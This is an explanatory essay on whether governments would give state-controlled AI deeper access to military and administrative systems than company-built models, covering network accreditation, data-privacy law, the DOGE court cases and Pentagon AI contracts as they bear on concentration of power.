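# Government-controlled and privately developed AI: access to state systems and the concentration of power

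## What counts as a government-controlled AI, and what is access to state systems?

One argument in AI governance is that a government would more readily give access to its military, intelligence and administrative systems to an advanced AI it controls than to one built by a company. That easier access could concentrate power among fewer people.

Privately developed AI can gain access to state systems, as it did when the US Defense Department agreed in May 2026 with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies, partly because he thinks they are already embedding themselves in the security state. Adam Thierer reaches the opposite conclusion in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).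 Others doubt that the question will ever arise, because a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished", according to the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI*, and officials have little reason to open their systems to a model worse than the one they can buy. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "government-controlled" and "access" each cover several arrangements.

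### The range of control

Control runs by degrees, from a model that a state builds to one with which it has nothing to do.

1. A state agency builds the model itself. In the United States this remains a proposal, as in Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People*, a call for a program that the government would both fund and direct. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October 2026 is a coordinating task force and not a laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* makes clear.
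2. A state runs the project and draws on companies for people and equipment. The nearest American case is the Genesis Mission, a federal science program to which several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The fit is loose, since that commitment is of machines and not of staff.
3. A company builds the model under state direction. India's Sarvam AI stands at the mild end. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes the public money and computing power behind Indian developers and cites reports that the government may take a small stake in Sarvam. A "golden share", which gives a government a veto, would tighten the hold; Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions it among current proposals.
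4. A company builds the model and the state uses it under contract. In late 2024 Anthropic made its model Claude available on a platform of the defense software firm Palantir cleared for data up to "secret", as Scientific American reported.
5. A company builds the model and the state has no role. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to ordinary customers, looked like an example until June 12, 2026. On that day the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, and the company disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recounts. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Customers got Fable 5 back on July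 1.

For this argument, an AI is government-controlled when a state directs both its development and its use, whether or not the state owns the developer. Models built by a state or by state-run projects qualify. A company's model also qualifies if the state directs both, but a small shareholding does not give the state that much control. A model that the state only uses under contract is privately developed.

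The contract case is still hard to classify, because the parties share control and disagree about how much each should have. When Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, the Pentagon said that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the limits concerned broad areas of use and not operational decisions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Neither side disputed that Anthropic directed the model's training or that officers directed its daily work. They disagreed about who sets the outer limits on its use. On Kalash's account, a state can also gain influence without winning such a dispute, through equity, procurement, export controls and the allocation of computing power. This kind of influence, which stops short of taking over the firm, is usually called soft nationalization.

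### Four levels of access

"Access" is just as elastic. Take an imaginary agency that pays disability benefits and brings in a language model.

At the lowest level of access, the agency approves the model for use on its network. A caseworker can paste in a paragraph and get back a draft letter, but the model receives only what she pastes. At the second level, the model can search restricted data, such as claimants' files, medical reports and tax records. At the third, it can also act inside agency systems through an account with permission to make changes. It can book a medical examination, ask an employer for payslips, correct an address, or prepare a stop-payment order for an official to sign. At the highest level, the model makes binding decisions. It can stop the payment itself, and the stop takes effect even though no official has looked at the case. In a military staff, this level of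 access would let the model choose a target and give the order to fire.

Different people control these levels of access. The security official who approves the model for the network has no authority over the tax office's database, and the tax office can let the model read its records without giving it an account in the payment system. The legislature or the courts decide whether a machine may refuse a claim at all. Someone who reads an announcement that a model is "on" a government network therefore still doesn't know which records it can search, what it can change, or whether anyone must sign off on what it does.

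The levels also do not always come in order. An agency could make a crude fraud score binding when it is based on only a dozen data fields, while letting a far more capable model read all its data but make no decisions.

Outsiders mostly learn about the lowest level. Even there, approval can come before use. Breaking Defense noted in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that the Pentagon's May announcement named the networks but gave no date on which the models would be available. In July, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) raised with the department how it informs Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

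### Networks, accreditation, clearances and weights

A classified network is a computer network that a government keeps separate from the internet so that it can carry secret material. The US military has one called SIPRNet for material up to the secret level, the middle of the three main American classification levels (confidential, secret and top secret). The military also has a separate unclassified network, NIPRNet.

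For cloud services, which include most ways of running a large AI model, the Defense Department sorts information into Impact Levels by its sensitivity and the damage its loss would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 2 covers public and other low-risk data. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is legally protected but not classified. Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of that information, along with unclassified national security systems. Level 6, the highest in the guide, covers classified information up to SECRET. Recent Pentagon announcements also refer to "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense calls "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. An older edition of the guide had a section on services above SECRET, but DISA removed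 it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

A commercial service needs two approvals to get onto these networks. A military body must first sponsor it. Independent assessors then test it against the security controls for its Impact Level, and DISA's authorizing official, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization. This covers only that service, so approval of a firm's storage product does not extend to its chatbot, and a model that runs on another firm's approved cloud still needs its own authorization. Then the part of the military that wants to use the service must accept the risk to its own information, and its authorizing official issues an authority to operate. DISA can revoke the provisional authorization later.

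DISA requires an assessment and an authority to operate for government-owned services too. A military component that owns the infrastructure can have its own official sign the authorization, but that signature is valid only within the component. On paper, then, a state-built model would avoid some procedure when connecting to the network but would still have to meet all the security controls. Any larger advantage would have to come from outside the authorization process.

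Level 6 adds physical separation. The provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to federal customers, under a federal contract, in premises approved for classified work, although DISA expects the result to closely copy the provider's commercial product. The people who run it need clearances, which are government findings that particular people can be trusted with secrets. Second Front, a vendor in this market, lists US citizenship, a favorable background investigation and a SECRET clearance as requirements. Even people with clearances may see only what their work requires. Models do not hold clearances, and what a model can read depends on the accounts and permissions that officials give it.

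Separation also determines where the weights are stored. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. A model on an isolated network cannot connect to its developer's computers, so a copy of the weights must be stored inside the network, on machines owned by the government or a cloud contractor. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see it, has no technical means of controlling it and has no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had reason to emphasize its lack of control, because it was then fighting the Pentagon's finding that it was a supply chain risk, a supplier whose product could endanger national security systems, but the claim is consistent with how isolated networks work.

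Holding a running copy of a model is still less than owning it, because the company keeps the original and trains the successor. A contract to use a model may also give the state no right to examine or retrain the weights. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, remarks that China, if it is stealing weights from American firms, may have "more extensive access to frontier models than the US government itself has". He says this in passing and doesn't list what Washington holds, but the underlying distinction between permission to use a model and full access to its weights is sound.

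### Three variables that people run together

Arguments about a "government AI" tend to change three things at once: who controls the AI, how many leading projects there are, and how deeply the AI is integrated into the state. Integration means that work has come to depend on the AI and that the AI is hard to remove, which is different from how much access it has. A model that only drafts letters has very little access, but an agency that has let its letter-writers go will find the model hard to remove.

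Each variable can move while the others stay where they are, as a few imaginary cases show.

| Case | Who controls the AI | Leading projects | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Companies | Four | Shallow: officials use it for drafts |
| Only control changes | The state, which takes over all four and keeps them as rivals | Four | Shallow |
| Only the number changes | A company | One, after the others fail | Shallow |
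| Only integration changes | Companies | Four | Deep: payments and orders stop without it |

In February 2026, four AI models used by the Pentagon differed mainly in the last column. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was using Claude on classified networks, but OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok only in unclassified settings. All four were company models that the state used by agreement, so the kind of control cannot explain the difference. An official told Axios that the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications.

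The same episode suggests a rough way to measure how deeply a model is integrated. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Unnamed sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) estimated that it would take three months or more for the military to have such a powerful tool on those networks again. The figures are compatible because the first is the time to swap the software and the second is the time to restore the capability, which mostly determines how deep the integration is.

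Government control of an AI and the AI's access to state systems may still affect each other. The best-known case for a link is in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Forethought argues that a government has limited attention and only one president, so it will work more closely with each project if there are fewer of them. This is plausible, though Forethought offers it as a step in what it calls a rough research note and gives no data for it. The argument also depends on the number of projects, so it would apply to a lone private company as much as to a state laboratory. It therefore cannot by itself show that state control gives an AI more access to state systems.

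### Concentration of power

Let *N*(*d*) be the smallest number of people who can together make decision *d* and carry it out. Power concentrates when *N*(*d*) falls across important decisions.

In the benefits agency example, suppose that a minister wants to stop the payments of 40,000 political opponents without lawful grounds. If each caseworker handles 100 files, the minister needs 400 caseworkers to cooperate, and if half of them refuse, half of the victims keep their money. Approving a model to draft letters doesn't change this, since the caseworkers still decide. If the model prepares every order for an official's signature, ten compliant officials might be able to sign them all, and *N* drops from over 400 to perhaps a dozen. If the model has binding authority, the minister needs only the handful of people who write its instructions. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is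 general: the AI does work that used to require human consent. The extreme case would be an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize the state illegitimately.

Agreement here includes acquiescence. If a court can order the payments restored and have its order obeyed, the minister needs the judges not to intervene, so they count among the people whose agreement is required. An official whom the minister can replace the same day with someone more compliant hardly counts.

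Forethought instead looks at the number of independent centers of power, and also treats it as concentration when people outside the leading project lose access to advanced AI. The headcount *N* does not measure that loss of access. It would stay the same if the public fell far behind the government in what AI allowed each to do, as long as every veto inside the state remained intact.

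## Why might an AI built by the state be let into its systems more readily?

The formal rules for connecting to a government network give a state-built AI only a small advantage, because it has to meet the same security controls as a company's model. The case for expecting easier access rests on six claims, and accreditation is only one of them:

1. State employees already have security clearances.
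2. An agency can accredit a system that it owns.
3. No outside company can withdraw or restrict the system.
4. Officials trust what they direct.
5. A government can keep its own project secret more easily.
6. The state already has legal authority over its data.

Together they imply that an agency head choosing between two equally capable models would let the state's model read more records and do more with them. The comparison is fair only if the models are equally capable, since officials might well pass over a trusted model that does the job badly.

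### Proposals for a state-led project

Several of these claims appeared in 2024 in proposals for a state-led AGI project. In June of that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner placed this project inside the security apparatus. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility for handling classified material. They would accept "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The intelligence agencies would help protect the model from spies, and the government would guard the data centers. The companies would survive, in a position he compared to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thought AI developers, cloud providers and the government might form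 a joint venture that was "functionally a project of the national security state". He conceded in a footnote that this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one.

That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", which makes suppliers fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

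Private companies would have done much of the work under both plans. Aschenbrenner's project would count as government-controlled because he wanted the state to command both the building of the AI and its use. The commission's program could have been government-controlled or private, depending on the terms of its contracts. Neither plan relied on easier access to tax files or benefit records. Aschenbrenner based his case on espionage, the chain of command and the dangers of the technology, while the commission based its case on the need to reach AGI first. The two plans therefore support the claims about clearances, trust and secrecy much more than the claim about data.

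*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claimed that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and treated a national project's ownership and its chain of command as separate questions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposed seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development.

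By late 2026 the United States still had no such project, although Aschenbrenner's deadline had not passed. Within two months of the essay's publication, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that its early date for AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review on a personal blog, finds that his political forecasts have fared worse than his technical ones. It contrasts the security crackdown he expected with Washington's commercial deals and looser export controls. Aschenbrenner has since started an AI hedge fund (Fortune, 2025), so he now has a financial stake in how governments treat the industry.

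### Clearances and accreditation

State employees have clearances, but the government would also need people who can train a leading model, and Aschenbrenner expected them to come from the AI companies. He complained that those companies did not vet their staff. Investigators would have to clear the same researchers whether they worked for a state laboratory or a contractor, and the citizenship requirement would exclude many foreign researchers either way. The state has already cleared other people who would work with the model, such as the administrators who install it and the analysts who use it, but they would have the same clearances if a company had built it.

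Accreditation favors state-built AI a little more, because a laboratory inside the Defense Department already belongs to the organization that sponsors and approves products. But a model the Navy had accredited for its own use would need new approval almost everywhere else, including at the tax office.

### The risk of losing the system

A company can decline to renew a contract, hold back its next model or insist on its terms of use. A state that directs its own developers doesn't face these risks from them.

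How much an official should worry about a private developer withdrawing its model depends on the model's level of access. If a model only drafts letters for a benefits agency, caseworkers can go back to writing the letters themselves, but if it stops and starts payments, losing it for three months could leave thousands of claimants without money. Fear of withdrawal therefore does little to explain which models get onto a network, but it is a good reason for an agency to prefer a state-built model for binding decisions or the use of force.

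Even there the advantage has limits. On an isolated network, the installed copy of a company's model keeps running after a dispute, so the company can mainly withhold updates and successors. A state laboratory would also depend on suppliers. The projects that Aschenbrenner and the commission described would have needed private firms for computing power and expertise, and any of those firms could have delayed them. The government can use the DX rating to reduce such delays, but it can apply the rating to a contractor's orders as well as its own. A state laboratory can also fail its users without any company being involved, because Congress can cut its budget and a new president can close it.

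### Trust and secrecy

Aschenbrenner's argument about trust was that laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the government's power and its use of force in check, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He thought that officials in Washington would reason the same way once they saw how powerful AI was, and would want it under the chain of command that controls nuclear weapons.

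This is plausible for the Pentagon's leaders but less convincing for the rest of the government, since few officials would direct the laboratory. A manager at the tax office has no more say over how a Defense Department laboratory trains its model than over how a company trains a commercial one, and she can at least threaten the company with the loss of a contract. If officials trust what they direct, a state-built AI should have an advantage mainly inside the agency that runs it.

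Tight security also helps a state-built model get into intelligence and weapons systems, but it gives the project's managers a reason to keep the model out of benefits offices. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could protect its weights against a determined Chinese effort without extensive help from the intelligence agencies. Forethought replies that the government could give that help to several companies, or require them to reach the same standard. Even if the state does keep its own project more secret, each additional agency that uses the model adds people who know what it can do and accounts that an intruder could steal. A project that puts secrecy first will therefore have few users. Aschenbrenner recalls that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president, though he advises against repeating this.

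### Limited attention

Forethought's argument from limited government attention doesn't depend on any of the six claims. Forethought expects AGI projects to work closely with the US government however many there are, but to be more closely integrated with it if there are fewer. Closer integration would concentrate power further, because the project would get more resources other than AI, presumably including money, staff and data, and because the project and the government would become less independent of each other. In Forethought's diagram, several projects overlap with the government but keep their own centers of power, whereas a single project lies wholly inside the government.

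If the government has a fixed amount of attention for close work with AI developers and divides it evenly among projects, a lone private company would get all of it, while each of four state laboratories would get a quarter. On this reasoning, a private monopoly would have closer ties to the state than any one of several rival state laboratories.

Ownership would matter if officials gave more attention to a laboratory of their own. That is possible, but they would need some other reason to do so, such as greater trust. Forethought also does not claim that government involvement requires a single project. Its appendix lists defense contracts and public-private partnerships as other ways for the government to be heavily involved.

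Attention may also be less scarce than the remark about the president suggests, at least for the lower levels of access. Security officials approve software, and the government has many of them. The Pentagon cleared eight companies for its classified networks at once. A president's time is more likely to limit access when an AI would take part in decisions that only a president can make.

### Separate agencies, separate laws

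In the United States, the law mostly gives authority over records to particular agencies for particular purposes. People who say that the state already has legal authority over its data are treating the state as a single owner.

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits when one federal agency may disclose personal records to another and requires each agency to keep its records secure. Even within an agency, employees may see a record only if they need it for their duties, unless another exception applies. Tax law makes returns confidential and specifies which bodies the Internal Revenue Service may release them to and for what purposes. Federal health privacy rules cover Medicare and the veterans' hospitals as well as private insurers. Classified material is divided into compartments, and a top secret clearance alone does not give access to them.

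None of these rules depends on whether a state or a company trained the model that reads the records. Where the model runs and who can see the data matter more. Suppose a national AI laboratory belonging to the Department of Energy runs its model on its own computers. If a benefits agency sends medical files to that model, it discloses records to another federal agency and needs a legal basis for doing so. If the agency instead runs a company's model on its own servers and the company receives nothing, the records stay within the agency. In this example the private model is easier to let in, though the laboratory could match it by installing its model on the agency's servers.

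Agencies also compete for funding. An agency that has paid for its own AI may be reluctant to let another agency's AI into its systems, particularly if the other agency could cite that AI's success when asking Congress for more money.

### The DOGE cases

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) tested how far these barriers hold against people inside the state. President Trump created it by executive order on January 20, 2025, to modernize government technology and make it more efficient, and the businessman Elon Musk led it. Its staff wanted access to databases across the government and had the president's backing. The comparison is indirect because they were people, not AI systems, but a state-built AI that worked across agencies would need the same kind of permission.

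People associated with DOGE quickly gained access to systems at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on tens of millions of current, former and would-be federal employees. By March 6, 20 of them had received access to at least 14 systems, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*, and nearly all 20 had administrator-level permissions. The agency's own database administrators temporarily lost their access in the same period.

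The Social Security Administration, which holds bank details, tax information and medical histories, resisted for longer. Its career officials did not trust DOGE, a team that the president directed, with the data, and they resigned in a standoff over its demands. A new acting head then granted the access, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit recounted in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026).

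On March 20, 2025, President Trump tried to make such access the general rule. *Executive Order 14243* (2025) instructed agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, data, software systems" to find waste, fraud and abuse. It gave agency heads 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that hindered sharing. It also required "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, even where outside companies store it.

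The order covered only unclassified material. For classified information, it required only a review of whether agencies were classifying too much. Its main instructions applied only as far as was "consistent with law", because a president can withdraw earlier orders but not repeal the Privacy Act. A bill to write the order into statute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), went to a committee that December.

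### What the courts decided

The clearest ruling against DOGE's access came on October 20, 2026, when Judge Denise Cote held in New York that OPM had violated the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure between agencies and its requirement to keep records secure, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026). Trujillo is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the employees who sued.

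The evidence in that case is relevant to any plan to connect a general-purpose AI to government records. OPM's former chief information officer testified that the agency had granted some access because DOGE staff might need it later, even though it could meet a new request within minutes. Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law* reports that his former deputy testified to working on modernization projects at two agencies without seeing the personal data in their systems. The judge found nothing written at the time that connected each person's duties to the systems they could enter. OPM had also ignored the principle of least privilege, which limits users to the permissions their work requires.

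This difficulty is greater for a general-purpose AI. Part of its appeal is that nobody has to specify its tasks in advance, but an agency can't easily demonstrate a need it hasn't specified. The agency could give the model permissions for one task at a time, which the testimony suggests need not be slow, but it could not lawfully open every personnel file to the model in case some proved useful. Biometric Update expects the ruling to matter for agencies that are connecting AI to records they used to store separately, though the court was dealing with human users.

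In the Social Security case, the government came close to stating the argument for a single owner outright. Its lawyers said that because the plaintiffs did not object to the agency's ordinary employees seeing their members' records, they could suffer no harm when DOGE's employees saw the same records. The appeals court answered with a hypothetical case in which a psychiatrist gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient has clearly suffered an injury, the court reasoned, even though the psychiatrist and the janitor work in the same office. Nine of the fifteen judges agreed that the plaintiffs could therefore sue.

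In June 2025, while the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court let DOGE back into the Social Security Administration's records in an unsigned order from which the three liberal justices dissented (Fortune, 2025). On April 10, 2026, the appeals court vacated the injunction that had kept DOGE out. It found that the evidence available when the lower court granted the injunction did not show that the plaintiffs were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026).

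In January 2026 the government admitted that a DOGE employee had signed an agreement to share Social Security data with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. DOGE had also used an unauthorized server, and two of its associates had received access after a court ordered a halt in March 2025. The agency still did not know the full extent of what DOGE had seen and shared, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). These admissions also count against the idea that secrets are safer with the state's own people. The trial judge is now letting the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE disobeyed her orders, as Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports. On June 26, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland denied the government's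 motion to rescind or stay an earlier order in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026).

Other cases have gone both ways. In a separate suit by unions and veterans, the appeals court refused to rehear a decision against them, and their loss of the injunction became final in the spring (Mealey's, *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied*, 2026). In July, a Virginia judge let a challenge to DOGE's access at the Treasury and OPM go ahead (FedScoop, *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access*).

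The dispute over DOGE's access has also spread to the pooling of data between departments, which an AI working across the whole government would depend on. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the administration had broken the law by creating a centralized database of Americans' personal records, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in September and let states use the system, called SAVE, to look for noncitizens on their voter rolls. In October Sooknanan ruled against a separate transfer of voter data from the Justice Department to Homeland Security, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). The department said it was reviewing the ruling.

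The claim that the state may use its own data as it likes is therefore wrong in law, though it is closer to the truth as a description of what can happen. Judge Cote ruled 21 months after DOGE staff began to enter OPM's systems, and by then the agency had removed their access. She has yet to decide on a remedy. OPM's internal investigation found no sign that DOGE staff had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems, but they had been able to use it for as long as they had access. At Social Security, court orders kept DOGE out for only about three months, and not completely even then. Cote remarked that even rigorous procedures cannot secure compliance "by those willing to disregard them".

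DOGE's advantage came from the president's support and from agency heads who acted on it. It didn't matter who had built its software. If a DOGE engineer had run an AI model from an administrator account at OPM, the model could have read whatever the engineer could read, whether a company or the state had built it.

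## How much access do privately developed systems already have?

By May 2026 the US Defense Department had approved company-built models even for its most highly classified networks. It did so in stages, and the announcements sound alike but describe different things. A signed agreement commits a company to supply something. An accredited deployment is a model that security officials have approved and people on the network can use. Documented use means that an official, a contract or a well-sourced report describes what somebody did with the model.

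| Step | Signed agreement | Accredited deployment | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype contracts, July 2025 | Four companies | Not through the contracts alone | Claude, on imagery and other intelligence data |
| Claude through Palantir | Yes | Yes, on classified networks | In the Iran war, according to unnamed sources |
| Classified-network agreements, May 2026 | Some of the eight companies; others were still finalizing terms | Approved, but with no date for availability | Not officially described |
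| GenAI.mil portal, from December 2025 | Google, then OpenAI and xAI | Yes, for sensitive unclassified data | Office work, including reports to Congress |

Each step also needs to be classified by how much it allows a model to do. The four levels of access are approval on a network, reading restricted data, acting inside agency systems, and making binding decisions or directing force.

### The 2025 contracts

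On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question.

The department announced OpenAI's award a month before the other three, with a value of $200 million. That figure is a ceiling on what the government may spend and guarantees the company nothing, so it is a poor guide to what the department bought. According to HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, the department committed only $1,999,998 at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling. Later amendments extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's entry is current to March 31, 2026, a month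 after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, so either that work cost the government very little or the money came from somewhere else.

These prototypes were aimed at the third level, though a contract to build prototypes does not itself give a model access to any network. Breaking Defense (2025) described the planned agents as something like virtual personal assistants that would complete mundane tasks for people. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support, though it had earlier expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection.

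The July announcement also disclosed that the department was already using commercial models. CDAO was providing general-purpose models through an Army workspace to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run military operations. It had also embedded models in the department's data platforms, including Advana and the Maven Smart System, so that people could use them for work "within these data environments themselves". The announcement doesn't list the records that these models could search, but a model built into a data platform would be of little use unless it could read some of the data, so this was probably access at the second level.

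### Claude on classified networks

According to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic got ahead of its rivals on classified networks by partnering with Palantir, which the government had already approved for classified work. A company can form such a partnership without any change in who controls the company.

The guide also describes how the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude, separately from the Palantir arrangement, to analyze imagery and other intelligence data under the $200 million pilot program. That is clear evidence of the second level, because the model has to read restricted material to analyze it.

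The evidence about combat is weaker. Two anonymous sources said that American forces were using Anthropic's technology in the war against Iran. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". That phrase covers very different tasks. A model that searches a thousand intelligence reports for mentions of a missile depot helps to identify a target, and so does a model that ranks buildings to strike. Both could leave the decision to an officer, but an officer with ten minutes to review a ranked list of 200 buildings has much less influence on the outcome than one working from search results.

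The developer may not know which of these jobs its model did. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with Anthropic's statement to a court that it cannot see what a deployed model does on a classified network.

Anthropic lost its favored position when it refused to drop its limits on military use, but some government demand for its models continued. In May, Breaking Defense relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, which reportedly had strong cyber warfare abilities, even as the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. If those reports are right, a highly secretive agency wanted a capable private model badly enough to use it during a public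 fight with its maker, and officials who value capability that much will not exclude a model because a company built it.

### What the contract papers show

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork on the four 2025 contracts, and published its findings in September 2026. The outlet is a critic of the Pentagon and has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI, but its main findings are based on contract language it quotes.

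Under all four contracts, the companies and the department exchange information. The companies could receive test datasets built around military uses, briefings on "operational missions and threats", and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief the department on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google would also report on how adversaries of the United States use AI. Some of these briefings would be classified. The companies' engineers and policy experts would join the military in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises.

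These terms mostly concern what the companies' staff may learn rather than what their models may read. A test dataset lets a developer check whether its model can summarize an intelligence report correctly, but it doesn't connect the model to the intelligence agencies' files. The papers the government released therefore reveal little about which live databases the models can search.

The contracts with four private developers weaken one reason for expecting a state laboratory to have an advantage. A state laboratory's researchers could learn from colleagues what the military needs and fears, and shape their model accordingly. The contracts gave the private developers much of the same knowledge, with the stated aim of "iterative refinement" of their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

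An amendment dated February 27, 2026, which covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, also provides for the company to embed engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the companies are "far more closely integrated" into the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood. That seems a fair description of the development work, but it isn't clear from the contracts whether a command could still do its job if it lost the model.

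Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects to the contracts having the companies forecast the risks of upcoming AI models for the department. She calls this a conflict of interest, since the companies would be judging their own products, and wants independent assessments instead. This matters for access because a department that relies on a developer's account of what a model might do wrong will also rely on it when deciding what to let the model do.

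The government blacked out much of the rest. Later versions of the contracts added products and services, but the government withheld their descriptions as military secrets or confidential business information. It also withheld all of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this doesn't show how the military supervises their models, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government also removed the text under a heading in the February amendment about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". An earlier version of the contract described these models as having "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that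 this description remained in the final contract.

### Seven companies or eight?

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven companies would deploy their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A few hours later, the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted on X that Oracle had joined.

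Eight companies had agreements by the end of that day, but reports based on the morning release, including those by Noury in Military Times and by Telegraph India, count seven. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* counts eight. Armed Forces Press' *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* (2026) preserves the release's original text, while the version on the government's site, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists eight. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

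A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the eight companies had active contracts, while others had reached agreements but were still awaiting formal contracts. OpenAI said its part of the announcement referred to the deal it had struck earlier in the year. Nvidia's deal covered its Nemotron models and not its chips, according to a source familiar with it.

The list also overstates the number of rival models. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, which largely run computing for others. Two months later, Reflection had not publicly released any model, as the Office of Senator Warren pointed out when it asked why the department had chosen the company.

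In May, the eight companies gained access at the first level, on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The department said that the models would "streamline data synthesis" and "augment warfighter decision-making". Data synthesis would require access at the second level. "Augment" suggests that people would still make the decisions, and Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. But the department's statements describe what the models are for, and an official can assign a model a purpose without deciding which files it may open.

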